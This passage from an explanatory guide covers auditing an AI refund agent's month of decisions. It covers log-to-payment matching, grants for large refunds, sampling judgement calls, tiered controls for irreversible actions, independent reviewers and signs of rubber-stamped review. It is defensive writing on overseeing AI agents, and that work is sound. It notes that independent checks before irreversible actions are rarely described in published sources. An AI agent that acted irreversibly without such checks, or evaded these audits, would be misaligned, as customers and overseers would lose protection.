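For claims 1 to 3, the auditor checked every payment, every large refund and every ruling that a program can settle, so her lists of exceptions are complete and the retailer can work through them. But a complete list isn't always enough. If 200 of the 600 large refunds had lacked a grant, the approval control would plainly have failed, and she would have needed to reject the month even with all 200 listed.

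Claim 4 is different because she has no list. Reviewers can still read more of the judgement decisions, so the workflow should stay open for now.

### Why good results on one claim don't help another

The agent could have misjudged every photograph it saw that month without changing any of the figures the operating team might use to object that most of the results are excellent. The log covers 99.97 per cent of the payments the agent's system caused, 99.5 per cent of the large refunds had a valid grant, and 99.94 per cent of the checkable rulings were right, for an average of 99.8 per cent.

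Evidence can be combined when it bears on the same question. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives the example of an audit firm that uses an AI tool to pick out contracts with a high risk of misstated revenue. The firm's staff then test those contracts, and the firm combines the assurance from the tests with the assurance from its other work on the same assertions about revenue. In the refund case, customers' successful appeals and the reviewers' rulings both concern damage, so the auditor can consider them together.

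### When records conflict

Before trying to resolve a conflict between two records, the auditor should ask whether they describe the same fact. For example, the harness's log can correctly show a manager's click even though the grant is missing.

Suppose instead that the carrier's record says a toaster was delivered on the 3rd and the customer says it arrived on the 5th. One of them must be wrong, which matters if the return period depends on those two days. The carrier was in a position to know, but the driver may have scanned the parcel before delivering it. She looks for a third record, such as the photograph many drivers take at the door. She can't just count how many records agree, because the order database may have copied the carrier's date. If nothing settles the date, that ruling is undecidable, and she names the missing record.

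When two sources conflict and she finds out which one is wrong, she should also trust that source less elsewhere. If the log lists the 10 unpaid refunds as paid, she should be more cautious about relying on it for refusals, where she has no payment to check it against.

### Who may accept a gap

Some missing evidence can never be recovered, so a retailer that refused to close any workflow with a gap in its evidence would leave some workflows open forever. But if the operating team could waive gaps itself, the retailer would learn little from an audit. A reasonable rule is to accept a gap only if three conditions hold: nobody can get the evidence at a reasonable cost, the worst case is known, and the person who accepts the gap represents whoever would bear the loss.

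The refund that falls in the hour missing from the grant log meets these conditions. The auditor has looked for another copy of the grant, and only the retailer would bear a loss, which could be no more than the amount of that refund. The finance director, who does not manage the refund team, can accept that risk. Accepting it doesn't change the finding on the refund, which stays undecidable.

The gap in the evidence for claim 4 doesn't meet two of the conditions. Reviewers can fill it by reading more cases. And if the agent wrongly refused customers with broken goods, those customers bear the loss, so the finance director can't accept it for them.

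Zhao's worksheet has separate fields for the result, for gaps and next steps, and for matters that no record could settle. An accepted gap belongs under gaps and next steps. The entry should state what is missing, which claim it affects, the worst case, who accepted it and why, and what the retailer will change. For the lost hour, the retailer might keep a second copy of the grant log in a separate system.

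### Scaling the evidence to the stakes

Not every workflow is worth this much work. Audit firms face a similar choice about their own AI tools, and the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that some now certify tools in tiers and have procedures for escalating odd behaviour, though practice varies widely between firms. According to Shi and DiFranzo's *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it justifies before it runs.

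The table applies that principle to closeout. Each tier includes the requirements of the one above it.

| Tier | Example | Minimum before the action | Minimum at closeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and cheap | Paying a $20 refund | A limit that software enforces | Two-way matching with an independent record; a program's check of every rule it can settle; a small random sample of the rest |
| Costly, or affecting a person's rights | Paying a $350 refund; refusing a customer who may be owed money | For costly actions, a grant naming the exact values; for refusals, a reason and a way to challenge it | Every grant matched to its action; blind review of a random sample large enough for the agreed error rate |
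| Irreversible | Deleting a customer's account; telling a customer that a damaged heater is safe to use | An independent check that can stop the action, a person's grant for that action, and a record already stored elsewhere | Individual examination of every action, with no sampling |

One agent's actions can fall into all three tiers, so the retailer should assign tiers to actions rather than agents. Small refunds approved by the refund agent belong in the lowest tier. Refusals belong in the middle tier even when the sum is small, because many countries give customers a legal right to a refund for faulty goods. A refusal is also hard to correct if the customer cannot contest it. The CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026), from the UK and Irish accountancy bodies, proposes that accountants ensure the AI systems they use allow for contestability and redress.

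### Does checking cancel the savings?

A retailer uses an agent to avoid paying people to read every request. If people then have to check the agent's work, the retailer may seem to have gained nothing.

We can mostly answer this with the figures from the refund case. At ten minutes each, people would need 400 hours to decide the 2,400 judgement cases. Two reviewers who each read 149 cases need about 50 hours in total. A program checks the other 9,600 decisions. Somebody has to build and maintain it, but that work hardly grows with the number of requests. R-4 required managers to approve the large refunds anyway.

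The FRC's guidance also matches the amount of human review to the risk. In its contract example, nobody reviews the tool's classification of each contract, and the auditor checks only whether the output as a whole fits what she knows of the company. In another example, a tool summarises board minutes, but the firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes herself because it doubts that current models are consistent enough for a lighter review. This saves less time, but the firm considers it the more efficient way to get the confidence it needs.

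Still, the objection has some force. Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop watching each step, verification work moves elsewhere rather than disappearing. Part of the saving an operator reports may therefore be checking that nobody has done yet. If reviewers could never support claim 4 without reading nearly every case, the retailer would be better off letting people make the judgement decisions.

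### Evidence that comes too late

The opposite objection is that closeout happens after the agent has acted. If the agent told a customer on the 4th that a scorched heater was safe, even a perfect log at the end of the month can't prevent a fire in the meantime.

The highest tier requires so much before an irreversible action because a later check may come too late. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. Trying to undo the action may not help either, since restoring a file does not retract a release that others have already copied. At closeout, the auditor should confirm that an independent check ran before each irreversible action and could have stopped it. Without that evidence, she shouldn't close the workflow, even if the actions caused no harm.

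Operators may find this hard to show. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, technical documents and other sources about agents and coded how clearly each described certain controls.

| Function | Sources that describe it clearly, of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent checker | 4 |
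| Recovery or rollback | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

One person did the coding, the sample was not random, and deployed systems may have unpublished controls, so the counts don't show that controls are rare. But a buyer who relies on published descriptions will usually learn much more about how an agent acts than about how to stop it.

### Who counts as an independent reviewer

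A reviewer needs to be independent of the people who run the agent. She shouldn't have written its prompt, and she shouldn't report to the refund team's manager or earn a bonus for closing the month on time. A manager who granted large refunds shouldn't audit them.

She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Shi and DiFranzo note that a human reviewer may bring a different judgement but see only a summary the agent wrote. For example, an outside expert who reads "photo shows wear" without opening the photograph is still relying on the agent, despite being independent of the team.

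Professional guidance on relying on AI output is recent and mostly concerns tools that auditors use themselves, so it applies to a client's agent only by analogy. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the March guidance as the first on generative and agentic tools from any audit regulator. It calls for reviewers who are competent to spot likely errors, and suggests that they form their own view of some or all of the material and compare that view with the tool's output. The CCAB's draft treats undue reliance on automated outputs as a threat to objectivity, alongside bias and conflicts of interest.

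IESBA (2026), the ethics board for accountants, published a staff paper on emerging technologies in July and plans another on AI. According to *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, the IAASB's guide to using and overseeing AI tools on individual engagements is due in April or May 2027. The guide will explain existing requirements without adding new ones.

### What "verified" has to name

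The word "verified" is almost uninformative by itself. Shi and DiFranzo want anyone who uses it to name the checker, the evidence and the stopping rule, and to say how the checker is separate from the agent. While an agent is running, the stopping rule determines what happens when a check fails. At closeout, it must also determine when checking ends.

For the judgement decisions, a usable entry would be: "Two reviewers from outside the refund team ruled on 149 randomly drawn decisions, the number planned in advance, using the original photographs and messages. Neither saw the agent's ruling or the other reviewer's."

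### Signs of a rubber-stamped review

A careless review can produce the same signed form as a careful one, so the auditor should look at how the reviewers worked. The warning signs include:

- **Speed:** a reviewer who finished all 149 cases in four hours, instead of the expected 25, spent an average of 97 seconds on each.
- **Unopened evidence:** the storage system's access record shows that nobody opened the photographs.
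- **Too much agreement:** if each reviewer independently misjudges 3 per cent of cases, two of them would agree on all 149 less than once in 7,000 times. Perfect agreement suggests that they conferred or copied.
- **Borrowed wording:** the reviewer's reasons repeat the agent's phrases.
- **Odd timing:** the reviewer signed before the payment record arrived.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Some cases take only a minute to review, and a reviewer may have downloaded the photographs in bulk. Planting cases with known errors is a better test, as it is for managers' approvals, provided the auditor leaves the planted cases out of the agent's error count.

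### Why corrections don't settle claim 4

The retailer can correct the listed exceptions in a day or two. It pays the 10 customers, decides whether to recover the three duplicate payments, reverses the six wrong rulings and refunds the customer with the cracked blender jug. The team may then argue that the auditor can close the workflow because no known error remains.

For claims 1 to 3, this is nearly right. The past breaches still contradict the claims, but the checks covered everything, so there should be no similar errors elsewhere. For claim 4, the blender case was useful mainly as evidence about the 2,251 decisions that nobody has read, and refunding one customer doesn't change any of those. If the true error rate is at the upper bound, 74 wrong decisions remain.

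She has several ways to proceed. The hours are for one reviewer and double with a second.

| Option | Hours | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the other 2,251 decisions | 375 | The number of wrong decisions, and which ones they are |
| Draw 1,000 decisions afresh and allow seven errors | 167 | Claim 4 at 95% confidence, if the sample passes |
| Draw 313 decisions afresh and allow two errors | 52 | The 2% limit, but at only about 90% confidence |
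| Raise the limit to fit the upper bound | None | Nothing new |

The 313-decision plan would have been good enough as the only test, but a month with 2 per cent errors already had a 4.9 per cent chance of passing the first sample. To keep its total chance of passing below 5 per cent, the new sample must give such a month less than a 0.08 per cent chance. A sample of 1,000 decisions that allows at most seven errors meets that standard.

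If about 16 of the month's decisions are wrong, as the first sample suggests, the sample of 1,000 would pass roughly two-thirds of the time. If it fails, reviewers can read the remaining cases and get an exact count. The auditor chooses to start with the sample because this approach would take about 240 hours on average, compared with 375 for reading everything at once. If she had planned to review 313 decisions from the start, the first review would have taken only 27 more hours and could have passed despite the error.

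### The auditor's statement

> This statement covers the 12,000 decisions that the refund agent made during the month under version 2 of policy R-4. The workflow stays open until there is more evidence on claim 4. **Claim 1**, that the log and the payments agree, is contradicted. The auditor matched the agent's log with the record she obtained from the payment processor, which never paid 10 refunds that the agent had approved and paid 3 others twice. It also paid 11 refunds that a staff member made through the agent's account. Those were not the agent's decisions, but sharing the account was a failure of control. **Claim 2**, that every refund above $200 had a matching grant, is contradicted. Of 600 refunds, 597 had a valid grant from a person for the order and amount, and 2 had only a confirmation in a chat window. The other is undecidable because the retailer lost an hour of the grant log,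 a gap the finance director has accepted. **Claim 3**, that every amount and eligibility ruling follows R-4, is contradicted. A program checked all 9,600 decisions that depend on recorded facts and found 6 wrong, and the retailer has their order numbers. **Claim 4**, that at most 2 per cent of the judgement decisions are wrong, is undecidable. Two reviewers from outside the refund team ruled on 149 of the 2,400 decisions, drawn at random, without seeing the agent's rulings. They found one error, so at 95 per cent confidence the error rate could be as high as 3.1 per cent. Reviewers will rule in the same way on a new random sample of 1,000 judgement decisions, and 7 errors or fewer will support the claim. If they find more, they will read all the remaining judgement decisions, and the claim will hold only if the total number of errors is 48 or fewer. The retailer should now pay the 10 unpaid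 refunds, resolve the 3 duplicates, correct the 6 rulings and the error in the sample, and record whether it stands by the 2 refunds without a grant. If the new evidence supports claim 4 and the retailer has dealt with these corrections, the auditor will close the workflow with the exceptions above. If the evidence contradicts claim 4, she will reject the judgement decisions, and people must decide the wrong ones again. This statement does not show that managers read the cases they approved, that the agent will do as well next month, or who is legally liable for any error.

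### Events that reopen a closed workflow

Even if the new sample passes and the auditor closes the month, something may still come to light that undermines her statement. The closest the FRC's guidance comes to listing such events is its reasons for recertifying an AI tool: a significant update, a new use, observed faults, revised standards or policies, or the passage of time.

Those reasons concern whether a firm should keep using a tool, and not all of them carry over to past decisions. A new model in March doesn't make February's refunds wrong. A closed month should reopen when someone learns a fact about that month that could change a verdict, such as:

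- The lost hour of the grant log turns up, which reopens the finding on one refund.
- The processor corrects its record, or someone discovers that the agent could also issue store credit. Either affects claim 1, and perhaps claim 2.
- The checking program turns out to have applied a wrong rule, so it has to run again on all 9,600 decisions.
- A reviewer turns out to have seen the agent's rulings, which undermines the sample for claim 4.
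- A customer reports an injury from a product that the agent had judged undamaged. Someone should then read every decision about that product.

Only the claims that depend on the new fact need to be checked again. One successful appeal about damage doesn't reopen claim 4, because that claim allows for 48 errors. The retailer still owes that customer a refund. Several appeals about the same kettle are a reason to examine the other decisions about it.

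The retailer should decide before closeout who can reopen a month, and the operating team shouldn't have a veto. Customers also need a way to challenge decisions. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving anyone affected an identifier for the action, so that they can challenge it without access to the agent's full record. A refusal letter with the case number and the name of an office outside the refund team would be enough, provided the retailer keeps the photographs for as long as the customer may appeal.
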